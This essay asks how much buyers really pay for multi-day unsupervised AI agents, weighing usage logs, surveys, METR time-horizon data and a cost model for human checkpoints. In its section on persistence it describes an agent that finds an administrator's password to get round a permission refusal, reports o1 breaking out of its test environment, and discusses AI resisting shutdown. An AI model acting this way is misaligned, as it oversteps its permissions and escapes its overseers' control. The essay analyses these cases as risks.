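# How much real demand exists for multi-day autonomous AI agents

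## What would count as demand for a multi-day agent

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. A coding agent, for instance, searches a set of files, edits one, runs a test, reads the result and decides what to try next, until it finishes or needs a person. Agents can now work for hours and sometimes for days. How many buyers want days of unsupervised work is a separate question, and the answer depends on how we define "days" and what we accept as evidence of demand.

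Two examples lie near the ends of the range of time that coding agents work alone. A programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, to repair a failing test, and it works for less than a minute before stopping to wait for a reply. This is ordinary use, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds. At Monks, the marketing agency of S4 Capital, coding agents work unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours, and sizeable projects can take several days, according to Wesley ter Haar, the agency's chief AI and revenue officer, in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*.

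### Turns, sessions and runs

A *turn* is the stretch of agent work between one human input and the agent's next stop. The agent may stop because it has finished, has a question, or was interrupted by the user. A *session* is a series of turns in one working context, including the time the agent spends waiting for a person. If a programmer opens a session on Friday afternoon and closes it on Monday morning, the session lasts nearly three days, even if the agent worked for only four minutes. Published figures use both units. Anthropic's 45 seconds is the length of a turn, while Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on a software-analytics company's own data, gives a median of one minute for a Claude Code session.

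A *run* is the work one or more agents do from assignment to delivery, whether it takes a single turn or hundreds. A *checkpoint* is a point where a person reviews the work before it continues. Engineers also use the word for a saved state from which a program can resume after a crash, but here it always means human review. In an *unsupervised run*, no person approves, corrects or reviews anything before delivery. Someone may still inspect the finished product, and someone will usually have written careful instructions beforehand, as the staff at Monks do. But a user who switches off the approval prompts and then reads along, ready to interrupt, is still supervising.

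### Three meanings of "multi-day"

People who talk about multi-day agents may have any of three quantities in mind.

One kind of multi-day run is continuous computation, in which an agent or a group of agents works for days. In the runs at Monks, for example, several agents split a project among themselves, test their code against the original requirements and review one another's work as they go.

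Another is *task length*, the time a skilled person would need for the job. Most of the well-known charts of AI progress plot this quantity. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures a model's *time horizon*: the task length at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the common reading of this figure as the time an agent can work alone. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a 16-hour task, two full working days for the person, in a little over three hours.

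When measuring task length, METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could do them in parallel. So a company could run agents from Friday to Monday on a backlog of small, unrelated faults, and buy days of computation, without giving them a task longer than an hour.

In the last meaning, an agent exists for days or weeks but spends most of that time waiting. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's computing infrastructure, describes an agent that keeps its memory and identity for months, goes dormant when idle, and wakes when an email arrives or a scheduled alarm goes off. The agent in the guide's example is dormant 99% of the time. Prakash (2026) states in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* that "long horizon" in this sense has nothing to do with how long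 an agent can work without interruption.

Prakash's own example shows how much the three quantities can differ. An agent keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. When a part runs low, the agent collects quotes from suppliers, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and then waits three weeks for the goods. The waits total 23 days, or 552 hours. Prakash gives no figures for the work itself, so suppose that a purchasing clerk would need five hours to gather the quotes, compare them and chase the supplier, and that the agent does the same work in ten two-minute bursts. The task length is then five hours and the computation takes 20 minutes, so the agent's lifetime is about 110 times the task length and more than 1,600 times the computation. A vendor could truthfully advertise that this agent "works for three weeks", even though it computes for only 20 minutes.

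The stock agent also doesn't count as unsupervised, since a manager approves the price halfway through. Supervision is independent of duration, so a person can approve every important step of an agent that lasts for weeks, while nobody checks one that finishes in ten minutes. The most direct evidence that buyers want agents to work alone for days would be purchases of unsupervised runs with days of continuous computation. Evidence about long tasks or long-lived agents is less direct, and it first requires working out what it implies about demand for such runs.

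### Revealed and latent demand

*Revealed demand* is what buyers use and pay for at present prices and quality. *Latent demand* is what they would use and pay for if reliability, price, law or habit changed. For example, an accounting firm might refuse to leave an agent alone with three days of bookkeeping while one run in five goes wrong, but gladly do so if only one in a thousand did. That firm has no revealed demand for the agent, though its latent demand may be large.

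Any absence of buyers can be explained as latent demand. To be testable, a claim of latent demand has to specify which buyers would purchase what kind of run, and how much the error rate, the price, or the rule on human sign-off would have to change first. Anthropic's researchers describe a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users grant them in practice. That may well be right, but it doesn't establish whether something prevents users from granting more autonomy or they simply have no use for it.

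By these definitions Monks shows some revealed demand, because the agency both uses the runs and pays for them. Ter Haar counts tokens, the units of text by which developers meter the use of their models, as part of the "talent budget", so this spending competes with salaries. But the evidence comes from one firm, most of the work is on the firm's own software, and the claim that the agents made no mistakes over 36 to 48 hours is an executive's recollection, with no independent check. Work for clients is to follow more slowly, and the clients want oversight of their own. A stronger sign would be a buyer who chose to go without checkpoints when the same job was available with them at a similar price. That choice would distinguish demand for unsupervised work from demand for cheap software.

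A product launch is much weaker evidence of demand than this. It shows that a seller can supply something and hopes to find customers, but sellers also launch products to keep up with rivals, impress investors or learn what people will do with them. Demonstrations are weak evidence of demand too. Cursor, which makes an editor for programmers, ran a system of thousands of agents continuously for one week to work on a web browser, and the agents made the vast majority of the changes to its code. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that this began as internal research and that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use. The experiment is good evidence that week-long runs are possible, but nobody bought the browser, so it doesn't show demand for them.

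Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence of demand, because they measure only how a model performs on a set of test tasks. Vendors still like to present them alongside products. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a post for programmers, treats METR's rising chart and the launch of a new OpenAI coding model as parts of one trend. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most paid work depends on context that a newcomer lacks. METR (2026) warns that a model's 50% time horizon does not mean that people can delegate every shorter task to it. Where errors are costly and hard to spot, automation may be worthwhile only above a success rate of 98%. The scores are also not a reliable guide to multi-day tasks, because METR calls its measurements above 16 hours (two working days) unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in May 2026.

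People disagree about how badly the scores carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records that OpenAI and Google published of agents working inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, he estimates that the benchmark-derived task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. I would not rely on the exact multiples, because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a different index of model ability, Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself, and some of the gap arises because specialists work much faster than the contractors whose times METR records. But even a far smaller gap would make a score a poor guide to what a buyer gets.

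OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* offers some direct evidence on whether better scores bring more use. For 19 kinds of business department, it compares how much a new model improved on test tasks typical of that department with how much faster the department's use of OpenAI's most capable models then grew. The correlation was 0.34, so the gain in scores accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth. With only 19 departments, a correlation of this size would turn up by chance roughly one time in seven. The paper concludes that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but leave out much of what drives it. It measures usage by requests to a model, which may be of any length.

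### Why the question matters

One argument about the risks of advanced AI rests on the premise that buyers reward persistence, an agent's tendency to keep working toward an assigned result through obstacles and delays without being told to. If they do, developers have a commercial reason to train for it, and the worry is that this training will eventually produce systems that pursue stable aims of their own across many situations, including aims their developers did not choose. The premise is an empirical claim about a market. It holds if buyers pay heavily for runs that nobody watches, though the later steps of the argument could still be wrong. If buyers mostly pay for short runs that people check, the commercial pressure to train for persistence is weaker than the argument requires, or developers are pressed to train for something else.

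### What each kind of evidence can show

Usage logs are the most direct evidence of behaviour, because they record what large numbers of people did without relying on their memory or on honest reporting from people who want to seem modern. They do not show what people would have paid, or what they wanted but did not attempt. They can also miss multi-day runs. Anthropic's figures for turns cover only interactive use of Claude Code. Many customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, and for these the company sees individual requests that it cannot reliably group into sessions, so a 48-hour run would look like many unrelated calls. Logs can also overstate autonomy, because a person may later review the work of an agent that seems to act alone.

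Even complete logs can be misread, because the number of turns is a poor measure of how an agent spends its time. Suppose 9,999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 48 hours. The short turns add up to about 125 hours, so the long one takes more than a quarter of the agent's working time despite being 0.01% of the turns. Long runs could therefore be a tiny share of turns but a considerable share of spending. Total hours, in contrast, can overstate demand for long runs. In a later analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is heavy use, but it could consist entirely of short exchanges.

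Surveys and interviews can capture what logs don't record: people's reasons, fears and plans, and the purchases they considered and rejected. They are the main source on latent demand, but respondents don't have to act on their answers. A survey of AI use that METR (2026) published in May asked how much people actually spent on AI tools and how much money they would hypothetically accept to give the tools up. Only the first question measures money that people paid. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher would trade 30% of the team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. These researchers know the tools well and say they value them highly, but the question covered coding agents of every kind, not just multi-day ones, and the researchers did not have to make the trade.

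The same source values the median researcher's daily use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400. That figure applies OpenAI's list prices to work its models did for its own staff. AI companies' use of their own agents can show what skilled people do with generous access, and so perhaps where other firms are heading, but not what an outside customer would pay.

Revenue is the strongest evidence that customers pay for agents, but it does not show what kind of runs they pay for. A monthly subscription brings in the same amount whether the customer runs an agent for 45 seconds at a time or leaves it alone for a weekend, and a bill for tokens does not distinguish one long run from ten thousand short ones. Reports from single companies, such as the one from Monks, do tie money to a particular kind of run, but these companies have a reason to sound advanced, and companies whose long runs failed are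 less likely to publicize them. Measuring how much buyers spend on unsupervised runs of a day or more would require matching usage logs to invoices, and in most cases only the companies that sell the agents have both.

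## The argument that markets reward persistence

The worry that markets will produce AI systems with aims of their own depends on four steps:

1. Buyers value long unsupervised work and will pay for agents that can do it.
2. Developers therefore train models for such work, and keep and sell the models that do it best.
3. An agent can succeed at long unsupervised work only if it persists through obstacles.
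4. Persistence that works across many kinds of task amounts to *coherent goal pursuit*, which is behaviour that serves one stable set of aims across situations and over time.

Evidence about demand tests step 1 directly and bears on step 2 because demand affects developers' commercial incentives. It can't test steps 3 and 4, which are claims about the way capable agents work. Neither high nor low demand for week-long agents would show whether those agents have stable aims.

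The two best-known statements of the argument each cover about half of it. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that buyers and developers will both favour autonomy. Soares (2023) argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that long tasks require goal-directed behaviour. A reader can accept either claim and reject the other.

### Why buyers would let agents act alone

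Gwern's essay responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that developers could avoid the dangers of agents by building tools instead. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the result for a person to consider, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, and so can stop the system before it acts.

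Gwern replies that the person who reviews the result becomes the bottleneck. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that if one step takes up a fraction *h* of a process, speeding up everything else can never make the whole more than 1/*h* times as fast. So if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, better software can at most double its speed. The human's fraction grows as the software improves. If an agent works on a job for ten hours and a person reviews it for two, the review is a sixth of the total. If the next model does the same work in one hour, the review is two-thirds of the total. Dropping it would then save two hours, whereas even an instantaneous agent would save only one. Gwern argues that at some point it becomes worthwhile to replace the person with an AI that is worse in other respects.

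The person may not add much safety either. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later chose among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

Gwern concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want", because people want to reach their destination, not just get good advice about the route. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, similarly argues that driverless taxis could never serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action on the way. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users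 want it.

These are good arguments for autonomy, but they have little bearing on duration. A taxi ride may last half an hour, and a trading program acts in a fraction of a second. In both cases a person would be too slow to make the decision. That problem rarely arises in a week-long project, where an hour's review each day would add only about 4% to a week of continuous work. Waiting for the reviewer can slow such a project badly. An agent that reaches a checkpoint at six on Friday evening and waits until nine on Monday morning loses 63 hours, however short the review is. So Amdahl's law gives buyers a reason to remove checkpoints from long runs, but mainly where reviewers are often away and the agent has nothing else to do in the meantime.

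Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that competition will lead people to leave fast decisions to AI, such as those in missile guidance and financial trading. He expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, the criteria are vaguer and there is more time. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also propose several excellent options, and a person can quickly choose from a short list. Most work for a multi-day agent fits neither category. Rewriting a company's accounting software, for example, doesn't involve split-second or strategic decisions, so Drexler's distinction doesn't settle who will approve the intermediate steps.

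Another objection to step 1 concerns how quickly buyers change what they do. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies and still count as "normal" in the paper's sense. It argues that AI spreads slowly and that the people and organisations that adopt it prefer to stay in control. Narayanan's slides on the same thesis distinguish a new capability from the products built on it, early adoption, and users' later adaptation. His example goes from language models to AI code editors to individuals who make simple apps for themselves. For multi-day agents, the capability would be a model that can work for a week, and the product would add whatever a customer needs before leaving it alone, such as limits on access and a way to undo changes. Firms like Monks would be the early adopters. Adaptation would come when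 ordinary companies reorganise their work around runs that finish overnight or over a weekend, and a model's test scores don't show how long that will take.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that gradual early effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, and it limits what any single year's figures can show. Low use of long runs in 2026 would be equally consistent with buyers permanently wanting control and with products not having caught up with models. Gwern concedes that law, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, but insists that the pressure remains. A claim about lasting pressure is hard to refute with one year's figures, so it has to be tested against trends.

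### What developers would train for

Developers might train agents for long runs even if outside customers never asked for them. Gwern's essay also argues that agents learn better than tools, which would be a reason to build them regardless of outside demand. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to try next should outperform one that takes whatever data it gets. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. An agent can also behave like a tool by declining to act, so given enough training it should do at least as well as one. AI developers also use their own agents, which gives them another reason to build long-running agents that outside buyers may not want.

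Weak demand would therefore remove only some of the pressure in step 2. But the learning argument has limited relevance to multi-day runs. Choosing which photographs to learn from and playing Go are both kinds of agency, though neither teaches a model to carry out a week-long task such as repeatedly following up with a supplier.

Drexler thinks the market instead selects for the scope, quality and reliability of a service, and for how little time, money and human effort it takes to obtain, because these are what customers care about. He argues that many specialised systems, including some that develop new systems, could together provide anything a single general agent could, an arrangement he calls "comprehensive AI services". In his example of engineering design, one component discusses the client's wishes and another turns them into a technical specification. Other components generate candidate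 designs, simulate them and score them against the requirements. Human oversight adds value here because it is how clients get what they want. Developers judge each component by its performance on its own task, so competition tends to remove computation used for anything else, including, Drexler argues, thinking about world domination.

This objection applies more strongly to open-ended aims than to long runs. Drexler lists human effort among the costs, so a buyer could reasonably prefer a service because it needs no attention for a week. He also counts stable, task-focused agents as services. A week-long bookkeeping agent with a fixed budget and a closing date would fit his account reasonably well, and its commercial success would not contradict it. His more important concessions are that scientific curiosity and old ambitions will encourage people to build general agents with or without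 a commercial case, and that services that interact closely might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

The objection closest to buyers' current complaints is that buyers pay for reliability and for agents that stay within their instructions. Fortune (2026) describes excitement about agents that work through the night, including one user who woke to eight hours of finished work, but also quotes early users who called such autonomy fragile, unpredictable and laborious to manage. In a Stack Overflow survey of May 2026, reported in eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*, 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes. A proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others, summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), calls for measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags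 behind. If customers reject agents that exceed their instructions, developers lose money by making agents too persistent.

Whether this selects against persistence depends on the obstacle. If an agent is updating customer records and the database connection fails, every buyer wants it to try again. But if the database refuses the change because the agent lacks permission, most buyers would want it to stop and ask. An agent that instead finds an administrator's password in an old file and carries on has also persisted through an obstacle. If training scores only whether the records are correct at the end, that agent gets the same full score as the one that retried the connection. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions a real case of roughly this kind, in which OpenAI's o1, an earlier model, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

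So demand for agents that stay in scope can restrain stubborn ones only where someone notices the violation. A buyer who approves each change has a good chance of noticing, but one who receives a finished program after a week may see only that it works. The reply is therefore weakest for multi-day agents, the market the original argument is about, unless developers or monitoring software can catch what the buyer misses.

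### From long tasks to stable aims

Soares's post addresses steps 3 and 4. He says that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. This definition covers only behaviour, not feelings or internal states. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants checkmate to some degree in this sense, since it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

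The argument for step 3 is that the world is too large and surprising for an agent to plan a long task completely in advance. To reach a distant target, the agent has to notice what has gone wrong, find a way around it, and return to the same target. An agent that switched targets at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one. Soares finds this almost tautological, although he also calls the post "vague".

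There is a little experimental support for this argument. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long autonomous tasks. The researchers built simple tests of these abilities and compared agents' scores with their results on SWE-Bench, a benchmark made from real software bugs. One test of adaptability correlated with SWE-Bench at 0.95, and three other tests at more than 0.8. The researchers call the results preliminary. Stronger models also tend to do better on almost every test, so the high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Most SWE-Bench problems also take far less than a week of work.

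Step 4 is much harder to defend. An agent could count as wanting something in Soares's sense and still take its target entirely from its latest instruction. The stock-keeping agent from the previous section might chase a supplier through three weeks of delays, cancel the order without resistance when a manager says to, and pursue a refund just as doggedly the next day. It is persistent, though all that stays the same between jobs is that it does what the manager asks. But arguments about AI risk depend on agents having aims that survive a change of instructions and that people can't easily detect or alter.

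Soares tries to close the gap with a separate claim, for which he says he offers even less argument. Training an AI to achieve some target may produce an AI that pursues something else. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, but they came to want food, warmth and the admiration of friends. These wants served reproduction well enough until people invented birth control. An AI trained on many long tasks might similarly end up with a mix of aims that merely accompanied success in training. By then it would also be very good at removing obstacles, including anyone trying to shut it down.

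A later review of the post, printed beneath it, accepts that long-horizon ability and goal-directed behaviour go together, but lists three ways disaster might still be avoided. An AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put that first when it conflicts with its other goals. Its drive to finish tasks might not extend to betraying the people it works for. Or people might decline to build AIs that accomplish long-term goals autonomously, for example by keeping humans in the loop, despite the economic pressure to do otherwise. Evidence about demand matters only to this last possibility. Developers lose little business by keeping humans in the loop if buyers would keep checkpoints for their own reasons, but doing so takes restraint or law if buyers would pay heavily to remove them.

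### Two vendors

An imagined purchase makes the link between demand and persistence easier to test. A company wants its old accounting software rewritten. One vendor offers an agent that works around the clock for a week (168 hours) and then delivers the finished program. The other divides the work into 40 jobs of four hours each (160 hours in all), and one of the company's engineers approves each job before the next begins. Both vendors charge the same price and deliver programs of the same quality.

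If the quality is equal, the usual reason for checking disappears. If each approval takes fifteen minutes, the engineer spends ten hours approving the forty jobs, and at two jobs per working day the project takes four weeks instead of one. A company that cares only about the finished program should buy the week-long run. If it chooses the forty jobs anyway, it either doubts that the quality is equal or values the checkpoints for another reason. It may want to change the specification after seeing the first screens, stop paying halfway through, or show an auditor who approved what. Real buyers can seldom verify equal quality in advance, so when they choose checked work, we often can't tell whether they distrust the agent or would want control even if they trusted it.

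Suppose the company buys the week-long run. That supports step 1, but the company has paid for a program by a delivery date, and it may not know or care how the vendor produced it. One agent may have pursued a single goal for 168 hours, or a scheduling program may have given forty short assignments to fresh agents while other software checked the results. Vendors will use whichever arrangement delivers fewer defects at lower cost. The fleet still persists in Soares's sense, since it keeps returning to the same target, but no agent in it has had to pursue anything for more than four hours. Demand for week-long unsupervised runs could therefore be strong even if the market selects only weakly for persistent individual agents.

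None of these writers discusses this purchase, so the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. Soares's post is omitted because it contains no forecast about buyers.

| Position | Choice between the two vendors | As agents become more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern | Most buyers take the week-long run. | Buyers drop checkpoints, soonest where waiting for a person is expensive. |
| Drexler | Buyers take the week-long run if they can specify the result, and the checked jobs if they are still working out what they want. | Unsupervised work grows within bounded tasks, while people keep the choice of aims. |
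| Narayanan and Kapoor | Many buyers keep the checked jobs even at equal quality. | Runs lengthen slowly, as products and organisations change, and people keep control. |
| Buyers pay for reliability and scope | Buyers take the vendor with the better record of staying within its permissions. | Runs may lengthen, but agents that stop and ask outsell agents that push on. |

All four positions are consistent with most runs being short today, because today's agents don't meet the condition of equal quality. They differ more over what happens next. Gwern's account becomes more plausible if error rates fall and the same customers remove their checkpoints, or pay extra for work they needn't supervise. It becomes less plausible if agents become dependable and customers still pay people to approve work that almost never needs correcting. How customers respond when an agent exceeds its permissions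 to finish a job is a separate test, and it bears more closely on persistence than run length does. Customers who then give the agent more freedom are rewarding the stubbornness that worries Soares, while those who restrict the agent or change vendors are selecting against that stubbornness, even if their runs last for days.

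## Reliability, review costs and the best length of a run

The choice between the two vendors was easy because both delivered programs of the same quality. A real buyer has to estimate how often an agent fails at a job of a given length and how much it costs to have a person find the failures. With rough figures for both, we can estimate how long it is cost-effective to let an agent run unattended.

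### What METR's horizon measures

The best-known evidence on failure rates is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate. For most tasks, METR defines length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete the task. An agent then attempts each task six times independently, and METR's staff check whether it cheated the scoring in any attempt.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a commentary on the result, puts the model's 50% horizon at roughly 16 hours, the top of the range METR's tasks then covered. METR attached its warning about measurements above 16 hours the same day it added the model. When a model succeeds at many of the longest tasks in a test, few harder ones remain to show where its success rate drops to half, so small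 changes in the data can change the estimate a lot. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours.

METR has since added longer tasks. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), was published in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially and that the horizon doubles every four months. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that the trend might have sped up since 2024.

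The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 or 37 hours.

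The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

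### A constant chance of failure

Few buyers would hand over a week's work on an even chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a success rate at any other length. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human work. Its success rate then halves with each further stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive sample does, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If *h* is that horizon, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability

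2^(−*t*/*h*)

With a horizon of 16 hours, the agent completes half of all 16-hour tasks, a quarter of 32-hour tasks and about 18% of 40-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Ord asks why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. It would have to succeed on both days, so a 50% chance of success on each day gives it only a 25% chance of finishing both.

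Ord's explanation is that a long task has many steps, the agent has to get all of them right, and it rarely recovers from a mistake. If so, agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that means 5.2 hours, 2.4 hours and 14 minutes. Naam's figure of 4 hours for the 80% horizon is somewhat below the 5.2 hours that Ord's model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier AI model, showed a similar gap, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord thought a difference of this size could be noise.

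### How often it pays to check

The same model gives the best distance between checkpoints. A project is divided into intervals of task length *T*, each followed by a review. Running the agent costs *a* dollars per hour of task length, and each review costs *r* dollars. If the reviewer finds a failure, the agent repeats that interval.

An interval succeeds with probability 2^(−*T*/*h*), so it takes 2^(*T*/*h*) attempts on average. Each attempt costs *aT* + *r*. Multiplying the two and dividing by *T* gives the expected cost of one hour of progress:

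(*a* + *r*/*T*) · 2^(*T*/*h*)

Longer intervals lower the first factor, because each review then covers more work. They raise the second, because the agent fails more often and has more to repeat. Setting the derivative to zero gives *aT*² + *rT* = *rh*/ln 2, and therefore

*T* = [√(*r*² + 4*arh*/ln 2) − *r*] / 2*a*

At illustrative prices of $10 an hour for the agent and $50 for a review, and with a horizon of 16 hours, the best interval between reviews is about 8.5 hours of task length.

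| Interval, in hours of task length | Chance that the interval succeeds | Expected cost of an hour of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | $63 |
| 4 | 84% | $27 |
| 8.5 | 69% | $23 |
| 16 | 50% | $26 |
| 40 | 18% | $64 |

Checking every hour wastes about as much money as waiting until hour 40, but any interval from 5 to 14 hours costs within 9% of the minimum. The best interval also ranges from 5 to 14 hours if the horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, so an error of that size should matter little.

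Cheaper computation lengthens the best interval only up to a point. Since *aT*² can't be negative, the equation above implies that *T* is never more than *h*/ln 2, or about 1.44*h*, which is 23 hours for a 16-hour horizon. This limit holds even if computation is free, because every failed attempt still uses up a review. It also holds however expensive the reviews are. If each checkpoint costs $500 instead of $50, because the project stands idle until somebody returns to the office, the best interval rises to about 17 hours, still well short of a 40-hour week. Gwern argues that slow human reviewers push buyers to remove checkpoints. Slow reviews do favor longer intervals, but they can't justify very long ones if there is a reviewer at each checkpoint and the failure rate is fixed.

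Reviewing a week's work also takes longer than reviewing an afternoon's. If a review costs $20 for every hour of work reviewed, on top of the $50, this has the same effect on the formula as raising *a* from $10 to $30, and the best interval falls to about 5.4 hours.

All these figures are in human working time. An agent five times as fast as a person does 8.5 hours of work in about 100 minutes, so the reviewer would have work to review several times a day. At the original prices, a 40-hour interval would be best only once the horizon reached about 250 hours. That is four doublings from 16 hours, which would take 16 months if the horizon keeps doubling every four months.

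Performance on real work may give a much shorter starting point. In Naam's comparison of benchmarks with company records, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Under the constant-hazard model, the OpenAI figure implies a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The best interval would then be one hour, and an hour of progress would cost about $138. At that price, a company might well prefer to pay a programmer. The earlier caveats about Naam's comparison apply here too.

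### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord no longer thinks that the risk of failure is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a later analysis that adds a second parameter, *k*, to the model, so that the success rate becomes 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). The risk is constant when *k* is 1, as before, and falls over the course of the task when *k* is below 1. The estimates of *k* for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for people is about 0.37.

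A lower *k* raises the estimated success rate on long tasks and lowers it on short ones. With a 16-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.6, the success rate on a 40-hour task rises from 18% to 30%, but the 80% horizon falls from 5.2 hours to 2.4, and the 99% horizon falls from 14 minutes to about 50 seconds. Ord warns against relying on any estimate at 99%, because another curve that fits the data slightly better gives a horizon 20 times as long. This uncertainty is a serious problem for buyers, since much useful work needs a success rate of about 99%.

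Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show that the risk falls during a task, because they compare different tasks, some of which suit an agent better than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on half of a company's jobs and 4 hours on the rest. It completes 58% of the eight-hour jobs. If every job had the same constant risk, it would complete 34% of the 16-hour jobs. It completes 45%, because nearly all of its successes at that length come from the jobs that suit it. The risk therefore appears to fall as jobs get longer, even though it stays constant within each job.

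There is good evidence that tasks differ in this way. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao's test uses repeated attempts at the same task. If each task has its own constant hourly risk of failure, two attempts at a four-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at an eight-hour task, because the agent faces eight hours of risk either way. If the risk rises during a task, the two four-hour attempts should do better, because they avoid the riskier second half of the eight-hour task. No model's results in METR's data gave clear evidence of a falling risk. In the older of the two data releases, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising risk, even when Zhao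 compared only attempts launched at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer release, only three of five did, and when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of ten did.

I would treat the rising risk as only a possibility. The test assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length, an assumption the data can't confirm. The test also can't distinguish mistakes that accumulate during a task from tasks that become disproportionately hard as they get longer, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Zhao also reports using AI assistants for much of the mathematics and coding, and checking the proofs and results.

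The dispute makes little difference to the best interval at the example's prices. If the risk resets after each checkpoint, the best interval is about 10.5 hours when *k* is 0.6 for every job, and 8.3 hours when *k* is 2, which is roughly Zhao's median for the leading models in the newer release. The limit with free computation changes far more, from 23 hours to 69 when *k* is 0.6 and to 14 when *k* is 2. So if computation becomes very cheap, whether it is worth leaving an agent to do several days of human work will depend on the value of *k*, which is still unsettled.

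### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an agent that fails a task once may succeed next time. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that on many tasks it won't, however many times it tries. For those tasks, a checkpoint is valuable because it lets the buyer find out early that a person has to take over. That favours a first review well before hour eight, with longer intervals afterwards if the work is going well.

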